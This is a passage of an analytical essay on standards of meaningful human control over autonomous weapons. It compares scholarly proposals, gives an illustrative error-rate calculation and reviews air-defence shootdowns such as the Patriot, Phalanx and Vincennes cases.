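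Crootof also used one of the robot arms control committee's standards, but only to classify weapons. The American C-RAM gun, a land version of the Phalanx, and Israel's Iron Dome both need an operator's permission to fire, and the operator has seconds to decide. Crootof thought that such approval could be a rubber stamp. Using a test she took from the committee, she wrote that a system is "effectively autonomous" unless the operator has enough time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. The committee would forbid attacks that fail its test, which she observed would rule out many weapons already in use.

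### Seven test weapons under three standards

The table assumes a trained crew with good intelligence, using the weapon as its designers intended, without a camera or data link. "Disputed" means the result depends on how one reads the standard.

| Test weapon | Article 36, 2013 | Robot arms control committee, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
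| Self-destructing anti-vehicle mine | Disputed | Fails | Disputed |
| Missile, lock-on before launch | Passes | Disputed | Passes |
| Missile, lock-on after launch | Disputed | Fails | Passes |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Disputed | Fails | Passes |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Disputed | Fails | Disputed |
| Learning weapon that hunts people | Fails | Fails | Fails for now |

At least four lawful weapons fail in the committee's column, which supports premise 2. The only weapon that might pass is the missile that locks on before launch. Its pilot can deliberate about one particular aircraft but cannot call the missile back. The missile fails if an attack lasts until impact, because the pilot then has no way to abort it. It passes if it is enough that he can decline to fire, or break off after the first shot.

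Several results under Article 36's standard depend on what counts as one attack and which object the information has to cover. Whoever lays an anti-vehicle mine knows where it is and how long it will last, but not which vehicle will set it off. That information may still be adequate on a road closed to civilians for a few days. But if three vehicles set off mines in the same minefield on three different days, these look like separate attacks that each needed fresh thought.

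A crew that fires a missile with lock-on after launch knows why it proposed a particular ship as the target, but the missile may home on a neighbouring ship about which the crew has made no decision. The missile therefore meets the requirement to know why a target was proposed only if that requirement concerns the object the crew meant to hit, and not whatever the missile might hit. A crew takes a positive action by switching on a close-in gun in automatic mode, which is enough if firing at a whole incoming salvo counts as one attack. If firing at each incoming missile counts as a separate attack, no person initiates any of the attacks.

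The loitering munition usually destroys itself in a single strike, so there is only one attack to consider. Its operator knows that a certain kind of radar signal will trigger the strike, but not where it will happen, so he can't know much about the surroundings unless the search area is small. The learning weapon fails more clearly, because it would carry out one attack after another among civilians with nobody considering any of them.

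Horowitz and Scharre's components are the most lenient of the three. A soldier who lays anti-personnel mines makes a conscious decision and, with training, knows exactly how they work. He cannot have enough information to ensure that their use will be lawful for the next ten years, but he arguably does if his unit fences the field, guards it for a week and then clears it. The odd result is that his use of the mines would meet the components, even though the Ottawa Convention forbids it in all circumstances. The timed anti-vehicle mine also meets them if the person laying it can rule out civilian traffic until it destroys itself.

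### Would a wide-area hunting weapon pass?

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search 10,000 square kilometres of desert for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. Her staff report that nobody lives there. Engineers have tested the weapon thoroughly and she has trained with it, but she does not know whether the area contains any radars.

The commander makes an informed, conscious decision about the use of a weapon, so she meets the first component. The weapon's testing and her training satisfy the third. The second refers to what she knows about "the target", which could mean that she must have a particular one in mind. But Horowitz and Scharre can't require that, because they count a close-in gun as under meaningful control even though its crew has no particular missile in mind when switching it to automatic mode. If knowing the type of target is enough, the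 commander meets all three components. The close-in gun does differ in having a supervisor who watches it, but none of the components mentions supervision.

This is awkward for Horowitz and Scharre, because they had objected that the campaigners' definitions failed to capture what is new about autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), given a month after their paper, Scharre told delegates in Geneva that the new feature was the machine, instead of a person, deciding that "this particular target will be engaged with force". The commander in the desert has handed over that decision, and the three components do not account for this.

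The second component is more restrictive in a city. No commander today could have sufficient information to ensure that a weapon searching for fighters among civilians would attack only lawful targets, and a weapon that keeps learning in use is difficult to test in advance. The learning weapon therefore fails for now because of its error rate. If software came to recognise fighters as reliably as soldiers do, a commander could claim to have sufficient information, and nothing else in the components would rule out using the weapon.

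Horowitz and Scharre might accept this. They wrote that meaningful human control should mainly help ensure that people use weapons lawfully, and they asked what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon met every legal requirement. Someone who thinks none would remain can regard the looseness of the components as harmless.

Scharre himself gave part of an answer in the CNAS presentation. He said some concerns would remain even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law, because "some things are legal, but immoral", and others are legal and moral but still unwise. He cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs interacted too fast for people to intervene, and the American stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. Opposing weapons could interact in the same way, and states are unlikely to show each other their algorithms. A commander can therefore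 understand her own weapon well and still be unable to predict how it will behave when it meets the enemy's.

The components may also fail to secure accountability, which was their main purpose. Crootof argued that an operator with sufficient information and training could make an informed decision to deploy a well-tested and largely predictable weapon, and the weapon could still do something unforeseen that seriously violates the law. Because international criminal law requires wilful conduct, she argued, nobody could be convicted, even if everyone knew who was supposedly in control. She proposed a system of civil liability for states instead.

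The components also rely heavily on terms they leave undefined. Crootof predicted that states would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper training". She listed three meanings that governments might already give to meaningful control: a person's approval of each action, a power of veto, or only the original programming. According to one observer she cites, an American delegate implied at the 2014 meeting that people obviously control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for programming them.

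Horowitz and Scharre left open who has to exercise control. It might be the officer who orders a particular attack, the general who sets the rules of engagement, or even the designers who make lawful use possible. If the general's decision were enough, one approval at the start of a campaign could cover every strike made during it by a fleet of weapons that hunt for targets.

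## Control through predictability and limits on time, area and targets, 2016 to 2021

A control standard can limit how much a single decision authorises. That would rule out a general's blanket approval for a whole campaign without requiring a judgement on each target. A commander can foresee fairly well what a weapon might hit if she switches it on for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not if she releases it over a province for a month.

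In control by bounded use, people limit in advance the time, the area, the kinds of target and the number of engagements, so that what they knew at activation is still true when the weapon strikes. Treaties on mines have contained such limits since 1907, mostly as practical compromises. From 2016, researchers tried to explain why the limits might amount to control. If they are right, the critics are wrong in their fourth premise, that only a judgement on each target can exclude dangerous new weapons.

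### Roff and Moyes's four elements

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, began with tools in general before turning to weapons. Roff had surveyed the autonomous functions of existing weapons, Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, and they wrote the paper for the CCW's expert meeting that April. They treat a tool as a way of turning a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting. The user therefore has to understand the intention, the tool and the setting. They list four elements of control:

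- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, which means that an operator can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Their demand for timely intervention is weaker than the robot arms control committee's demand for a means of aborting an attack. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene instead of a person. A timer that destroys a mine therefore partly meets the demand, even though nobody can recall the mine.

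In an attack, a commander weighs the effects she expects from the weapon against the risk of unwanted results. Roff and Moyes write that she will usually be less able to predict the outcome if the weapon is less reliable, the setting is more complex, or the weapon operates over a wider area or for longer. This is the main argument for limiting how weapons are used.

Roff and Moyes also argue that someone at the tactical level, where people conduct particular attacks, must exercise control, so a general's order is not enough. They say a weapon may not move from one attack to the next until a person has ordered the new attack and judged whether it is lawful. But they concede that the law doesn't specify how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. They fear that autonomous weapons will lead people to stretch the word "attack" to cover whole operations, and they want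 the requirement of human control to prevent this.

That argument is close to circular. Human control has to cover each attack, but only that requirement stops a month of strikes from counting as one attack. An independent limit on time or area would solve this, but Roff and Moyes write that where to set the limit is a political choice, which they leave to governments. They also leave open how far present practice should shape future expectations, so they do not treat weapons accepted today as a fixed standard.

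### Three senses of predictability

A weapon's mechanism can be predictable when its effects are not. An engineer wants to know whether the same signal always produces the same response. A commander also needs to know what the weapon will strike, where and when, and what harm will follow, including to people near the target.

A pressure mine has a very predictable mechanism, but what it will strike is much less predictable, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will come past. The harm is less predictable than the mechanism but more predictable than the target, since the explosion is much the same each time but the victim may be alone or in a crowd. A satellite-guided bomb has a predictable mechanism and a known point of impact, so the uncertainty is mostly about who will be there.

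According to the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini, British military doctrine claimed that people can entirely foresee what an automatic weapon will do once they know its rules. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they object that the surroundings also determine what a weapon does, especially in a city, where an enemy is trying to cause surprises. Someone who knew all the rules inside a mine still could not predict whom it would kill.

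The tests that Horowitz and Scharre relied on can establish how a mine's mechanism behaves, but only knowledge of the place, or limits on where and for how long the mine is live, can make its victims more predictable.

Systems that learn are harder to predict, even in the engineer's sense. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which researchers showed deliberately misleading images to software that had learned to recognise objects, and it mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. They add that a weapon could perform as well as soldiers on average and still make a disastrous error in a situation where a person would not. If a weapon goes on learning after activation, its behaviour during testing is not a reliable guide to its behaviour a week later.

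### The SIPRI and Red Cross study of 2020

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into practical measures. SIPRI and the ICRC produced the study after a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. It recommends control measures that reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit, and sorts them into three kinds.

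Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit its targets, where and for how long it operates, and the effects of its warhead. They also include mechanisms that switch it off or make it fail safely. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. The user either picks a place without civilians or keeps them out while the weapon is active, for example by fencing a minefield. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

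None of the three is sufficient in every case. Boulanin and colleagues consider a target profile that matches only tanks or incoming munitions less worrying than one that also matches vehicles civilians use. An army can also programme a weapon to avoid schools and hospitals. But no profile can detect a change in an object's legal status, such as when an army requisitions a truck, so even a narrow profile cannot guarantee a lawful strike.

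Supervision that is more than nominal takes many people. The study cites research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who concluded that the number of people overseeing a system should equal the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads they carry, plus one safety officer. One aircraft with one payload would need three people, and a fleet of ten such aircraft would need 21. Armies that want large fleets to save personnel will be reluctant to assign that many people, so they have a reason to rely on limits set in advance.

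The experts at the workshop split much as the British ministry and Article 36 had. Some thought these measures compensate for current weaknesses in the technology, while others held that the law requires people to judge each attack however good the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum.

Boulanin and colleagues sum up the requirement in two parts. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the particular environment, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. Like the ICRC's position paper, the study treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated. Its reason is that anyone in the weapon's area who fits the target profile is in danger from then on. As a precedent it uses mines, which critics had used to argue against control standards. It cites a 1982 survey by a society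 of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much the different limits matter. Suppose a weapon is active over an area of A square kilometres for t hours. Objects or people it should not strike enter each square kilometre at a rate of r an hour, and the weapon mistakes a fraction p of them for targets. Then

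expected wrong engagements = r × A × t × p

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. For every weapon, r is 0.01, which means that one non-target enters each square kilometre every hundred hours. The gun covers a circle with a radius of two kilometres, and a mine explodes under everyone who enters the minefield.

| Weapon | Area (sq km) | Time active | Chance of a false match | Expected wrong engagements |
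|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | 12.6 | 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Searching missile | 50 | 2 minutes | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Loitering munition | 100 | 2 hours | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Minefield | 1 | 1 year | 1 | 88 |

One non-target an hour enters the loitering munition's 100 square kilometre area, so two enter during its flight. Each has a one in ten chance of a false match, so the munition makes one wrong engagement in every five missions on average. The gun makes one in about every 240 periods of automatic mode, and the missile makes one in every 600 launches. The minefield kills or injures almost 88 people or groups a year.

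Duration accounts for most of the difference between the weapons' figures. A year is more than 260,000 times as long as two minutes, while the largest area is only 100 times the smallest and the false-match rates differ by a factor of ten. If all four weapons were active for one hour, the minefield, which covers the smallest area, would have the lowest figure, at 0.01, against 0.013 for the gun, 0.05 for the missile and 0.1 for the loitering munition. Area matters slightly more than duration between the loitering munition and the gun, because the loitering munition covers eight times the area and is active for six times as long.

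Each kind of control measure changes a different term. If every mine destroyed itself after 30 days, the minefield's figure would fall from 88 to about 7. If a fence also kept out 99 of every 100 people, the figure would fall to 0.07, lower than the loitering munition's. These reductions assume that the timers work and the fence stays up, and armies' record in past wars gives little reason to rely on the fence.

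The formula counts only non-targets that arrive while the weapon is active, not those already there. If each non-target stays for an hour on average, there will be 0.01 in each square kilometre at any moment, or an average of one in the missile's search area for every two launches. With the same chance of a false match, these add 0.05 to the missile's figure of 0.002 and 0.013 to the gun's. The missile then looks about three times as dangerous as the gun instead of less than half as dangerous. For a weapon that searches briefly, knowing what is in the area at launch matters much more than cutting the search from two minutes to one.

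The rate of entry is also unlikely to stay constant. Farmers may avoid a field during the fighting and return every day after the war, which makes a long-lived weapon worse than calculated. Mistakes are not independent either. If a gun's computer mistakes a particular airliner's flight path for an attack, it may do so each time the airliner comes over, and an enemy can learn to provoke mistakes.

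Some of the factors left out make the figures too high. A minefield cannot cause more explosions than it has mines, and a person can cross it without stepping on one. A missile can strike only once. The gun's supervisor can switch it off after its first error, which the munition's user may be unable to do.

The result also counts mistakes rather than measuring harm, so shooting down an airliner and wounding one farmer each count as one. It leaves out civilians killed beside a correctly identified radar, whom the rule of proportionality exists to protect, and the military advantage that the rule weighs against their deaths. The calculation therefore covers only what a weapon will strike, and it depends on a false-match rate that nobody can measure accurately before a battle.

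### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argued in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that no single rule could cover every weapon. They published the paper through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose 2014 standards Scharre had ridiculed with his remark about the catapult. They partly agreed with him, writing that a strict rule for all weapons risked banning some that nobody had seriously disputed, such as the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German system that protects bases against shells and rockets.

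In their view, human control has to do three things, which match the concerns that Horowitz and Scharre had found in the literature: act as a fail-safe, keep somebody answerable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. They then set out five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
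3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and engages targets with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree by treaty on exceptions for specific weapons and uses, depending on the weapon's task, the place, and features such as loitering, learning or acting in swarms. Level 3 might suit a planned strike on a known target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It would also be the minimum for attacks on people in deserts or on the high seas, where there are no civilians but an enemy may still surrender. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive systems like the Phalanx. Any weapon that loiters or learns should be pushed towards levels 1 and 2.

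Level 1 covers a missile that locks on before launch. It also covers a salvo of missiles that divide up a column of tanks, because the person who fired had identified that particular column. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt the Brimstone when its operator assigns it an area to search, since the missile then makes part of the decision instead of a person. They add that the original Brimstone, which had only an autonomous mode, did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore asked for a version with laser guidance, so that a person could select the target. This suggests that armed forces have reservations about missiles that search for their own targets.

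In their view, level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits set in advance are so strict that every targeting decision is "entirely and reliably traceable" to a person. A small enough area and a short enough time could therefore satisfy them, but they do not say how small or how short. An anti-vehicle mine has no supervisor and nobody approves its victims, so it belongs at level 5 and will usually fail the standard. Under their scheme, the critics' objection no longer applies to the close-in gun but still applies to the mine.

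Gubrud had also proposed a strict rule with negotiated exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version improves on this by making a state that asks for an exception show how a lower level of control still meets their three requirements. Its weakness is that the exceptions need international agreement. Until states agreed on one for the Phalanx, a crew that switched it to automatic mode would be in breach, and a government that relies on such guns would be unlikely to sign the treaty before the exceptions were settled.

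Amoroso and Tamburrini favor a strict default because it is uncertain what weapons will do. In 2021 they borrowed a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not come about without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that to claim such control, she must be confident that the battlefield resembles what she believes about it. While a Harpy is searching, the enemy can make her information out of date by driving a mobile radar from an empty hillside to a schoolyard.

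The philosopher Susanne Burri is less worried. She suggests that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where she can identify conditions that make the killing permissible, and that she is responsible if she uses it elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this assumes she can identify those conditions. If the weapon then misreads something in a bizarre way, she can plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and the engineers and manufacturers can point to their own limited roles. The dispute is partly about who should bear the risk that a reasonable prediction turns out wrong. On Burri's account a careful commander may take that risk, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would first require states to agree that the weapon and its use were suitable.

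### Ekelhof's argument from targeting practice

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that any analysis of human control should centre on how armies actually carry out targeting. Boulanin and colleagues, who draw on her research, describe a targeting cycle with many steps, in which planners, commanders and operators each exercise some control at different times.

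This helps with weapons that appear to fail a strict standard only because the standard covers one person at one moment. A pilot who relies on a planning staff, as Horowitz and Scharre allowed, may see the building below for three seconds and know little about it, while staff officers who have watched it for a week may control the attack far better. Her approach therefore gives critics a good reason to reject a rule that applies only to the person who fires.

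The Dutch government defended a similar idea, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this has some value for fixed targets known in advance. It works badly for targets of opportunity that nobody has identified at the planning stage, such as the radars a Harpy looks for. Boulanin and colleagues also hold that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use. Looking at the whole targeting cycle is a better way to find out who controls a weapon, but it does not establish how much control is enough.

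### Strict standards as "bans in disguise"

Nathan Wood (2026) goes further than the studies of 2016 to 2021 in defending limits set in advance. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he argues that a person can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. He calls some strict standards "bans in disguise", because they are presented as conditions for using autonomous weapons but no autonomous weapon could meet them. Like earlier critics, he objects that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out missile defences and tank protection systems. If each warhead counted as a separate attack, the requirement could also rule out ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads.

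Wood's charge is fair against a demand that a person supervise each engagement as it happens. It is less fair to Article 36, which he also criticizes, because the group's 2013 requirements did not include supervision during an attack. Wood himself quotes Roff as saying that meaningful control never meant direct physical control. Human Rights Watch, which he criticizes too, did not disguise its position, since it wrote in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee such control.

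Wood's positive case relies on the kinds of limits already described. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it only at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are asleep. They could also set it to fire only when several sensors indicate a target. In his terms, people then control the policy the weapon follows, though not the individual shot.

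Wood distinguishes between will-extending and will-offloading systems. A will-extending system carries out something its user has decided on. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a suitable weapon to do it, he meant to destroy each vehicle it hits. A will-offloading system takes over the decision. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to people, who then approve them because they trust the software more than themselves. A person approves every strike, as many strict standards require, but may no longer be deciding anything.

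The contrast usefully shows that human approval can be worth less than a careful limit. But it seems to describe how people use systems more than the systems themselves. Wood accepts that some users of recommendation software stay in charge of their decisions. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a location because planning software recommended that location has also handed over her judgement, even though the weapon follows her order exactly.

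Control in Wood's sense also allows very bad outcomes. He writes that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. By that reasoning, an army could have full control over a weapon that it scatters across a province, provided the people in charge understood it. In his account, restraint comes from their competence and from the law. He adds that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place, and that some weapons, such as those that learn in the field, probably ought not to be used at all. He shows that advance limits can amount to control, but leaves how tight they must be to other rules.

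### Who sets the threshold, and who chose the victim

The table rates the seven test weapons in ordinary use on each of the three senses of predictability. The ratings assume that the crew firing the missile with lock-on after launch has a recent position for one ship, and that the anti-vehicle mine lasts 30 days on a guarded road.

| Test weapon | How the mechanism behaves | What it will strike | What harm follows | Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme |
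|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | High | Low | Low | Fails |
| Self-destructing anti-vehicle mine | High | Medium | Medium | Fails, unless the limits are very strict |
| Missile, lock-on before launch | High | High | Medium | Passes |
| Missile, lock-on after launch | High | Medium | Medium | Disputed |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | High | Medium | Medium | Passes as an agreed exception |
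| Loitering anti-radar munition | High | Low | Low | Fails |
| Learning weapon that hunts people | Low | Low | Low | Fails |

The weapons differ by degree, and how they compare depends on how they are used. In the worked example, a loitering munition that searches 10 square kilometres for ten minutes has an expected 0.002 wrong engagements, the same as the missile. Bounded use therefore distinguishes between uses of weapons more than between types of weapon. This answers the fourth premise, because a rule could permit that short search and forbid a search of a whole province without requiring a person to judge the target in either case.

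Somebody still has to set the threshold. A limit of 0.01 wrong engagements would allow the missile and the gun in the first version of the calculation, but only the short search for the loitering munition. A limit of 0.5 would also allow the full two-hour search. Nothing in the idea of control favours one figure over the other, and a government that owns loitering munitions will prefer the higher one. States could still agree on a figure, as they have with other arbitrary numbers, including the 30 days and 10 per cent in the 1996 mine protocol. But the negotiators of that protocol could test whether a mine destroys itself in 30 days, and they could not have tested whether a commander had "reasonable certainty".

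Another objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a threshold. Suppose an army fences off a strip of land, warns civilians, confirms that only enemy soldiers can reach it, and switches on a sentry gun that shoots anyone who enters during the next hour. The gun's mechanism, its targets and the resulting harm are all predictable. Yet nobody decides that a particular soldier should die, and nobody would notice if he had dropped his rifle to surrender.

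Amoroso and Tamburrini think that human dignity requires a person to decide whether a target should live. They cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful when, in a sense, no one makes that decision. Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. That comparison leaves out the people who built and switched on the robot, and it is their respect for the target that is in question. Wood would say that the deaths carry out the will of the soldier who activated the gun, much as a grenade carries out the thrower's will when it kills people in a building whom he never saw. The analogy has some force, but the thrower is responding to people he believes are there now, while the gun's user may be deciding about people who have not yet arrived.

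The seventh weapon shows how the two objections differ. In its present form it fails because it is unpredictable, since it keeps learning and operates among civilians. Now suppose its makers freeze its software before launch and an army confines it to one square kilometre of a city, where 10,000 people live. If it encounters all of them and mistakes one in a thousand for a fighter, it will attack ten. If its error rate falls to one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.1, half the figure for the loitering munition over the desert. Under a standard based only on predictable limits, the weapon that hunts people in a city would then count as better controlled than the loitering munition, and anyone who wanted to forbid it would need another reason.

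## Accidents in air defence and the doubt about accepted weapons

Nearly everyone in this debate, including many campaigners, treats automatic air defences as acceptable. Gubrud's treaty would permit them, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would make an exception for them. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that the Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". According to the critics' third premise, any standard that condemns such weapons must therefore be mistaken. That inference is sound only if people accepted the weapons for good reasons. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts doubt that they did.

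### The catalogue of 28 systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) asked how decades of automation had changed the operator's role in decisions to fire. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 longer-range systems that defend an area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could find data, they also recorded how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once.

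Several of the close-in weapons reportedly need about six seconds to react. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts studied five shootdowns in detail, three of airliners and two of military jets, using official inquiries, press reports and research on how people work with machines.

They concluded that human control had shrunk as automation grew. A long series of software updates had turned crews from active controllers into monitors. The remaining job was small but, in their words, "impossibly complex". An operator has little to do for hours and must then notice within seconds that the computer is wrong, although he no longer takes part in the process he is supposed to check.

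Bode and Watts argue that this practice has created a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Armies came to treat a supervisor with a few seconds to object as sufficient control, though no government announced this. Diplomats who take existing weapons as their yardstick may write that low standard into a treaty. The critics therefore see the long use of these weapons as a reason to doubt that this control is sufficient.

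The catalogue is weaker evidence for this than the shootdowns. It relies on manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets and news reports, and Bode and Watts warn that such sources may overstate or understate what a system does by itself. The rules under which crews operate are mostly secret and change with the situation, so the catalogue covers what the systems can do, but much less how often people let them do it.

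### Shots that nobody chose

The best-documented case of a machine firing without a human decision involves the Patriot, an American missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, described its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Like the Phalanx, the Patriot has an automatic mode, but in its semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it.

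One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a mistake is more likely. Hawley's early studies found the Patriot's software too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

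That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they left operators too little time to manage each engagement. According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional investigation later put the share below 9 per cent. The official figures were higher partly because a success was counted whenever a Patriot exploded within lethal range of a Scud, even if it did not destroy it. Hawley recalls that the Army became complacent and that his warnings in 1992 had no effect. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

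During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet. Commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot, so they had crews put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false report that investigators later traced to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, readying a launcher was enough to make the system fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

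The order to ready the launchers activated the weapon, and the man who gave it either did not know that or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby rule was a response to the first accident, and it made the second possible because an order to ready the launchers now had the effect of an order to fire.

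The Phalanx gun has had two accidents of this kind. In October 1989, during an exercise off the American coast, the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, and the gun fired at the drone again as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the Phalanx on the USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse the missile's radar. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died. In both cases the gun was free to fire while a friendly ship was within range.

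### Crews that trusted or misread the machine

In the Tornado case, a person had a chance to judge. According to the British Ministry of Defence's account, which Bode and Watts quote, the Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado sent no identification signal, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, and both men in the jet died.

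It is unclear how much of the decision to fire was the crew's. Bode and Watts write that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in both wars with Iraq, while according to the British account, the crew launched the missile. On either account, the crew could have prevented the shot but accepted the computer's reading. British investigators also blamed the crew's training and firing doctrine, the identification procedures and the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment.

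A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. According to SpaceNews, the board thought crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also criticised the system that identifies friendly aircraft, writing that its poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" because many exercises had revealed it.

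The USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 although the ship's Aegis system, which combines its radars, computers and missiles, had tracked the aircraft correctly. On 3 July the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, while Aegis showed it climbing. A senior officer could have checked this but did not. The captain fired four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board.

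The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis had "performed as designed", since it could not determine aircraft types and its operators had to do so. The inquiry blamed stress and lack of time. Bode and Watts think the design contributed. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know of the change. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which had the same radar data but no Aegis system, held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

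Bode and Watts also examined two more recent airliner shootdowns. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier, and its air defence units had repeatedly heard that cruise missiles were coming. An Iranian commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them. If they are right, the operator made an error that the software would not have made.

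Much less is known about the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. The Dutch Safety Board found that a Buk missile hit the plane. The launch vehicle was apparently working without the command vehicle and larger radar that normally accompany it, so its operators probably knew little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet.

| Accident | Deaths | Mode | Who decided to fire |
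|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Not automatic | The captain, on a false report from his crew |
| Phalanx on *El Paso*, 1989 | 1 | Automatic re-engagement | Nobody, for the second burst |
| Phalanx on *Jarrett*, 1991 | 0 | Automatic | Nobody |
| Phalanx on *Yūgiri*, 1996 | 0 | Crew gave the order | A gunnery officer, too early |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Reportedly automatic | The crew accepted a wrong classification |
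| Patriot and F-18, 2003 | 1 | Automatic | Nobody |
| Buk and Flight 17, 2014 | 298 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tor-M1 and Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Probably manual | The operator |

The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for a gunnery exercise. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear.

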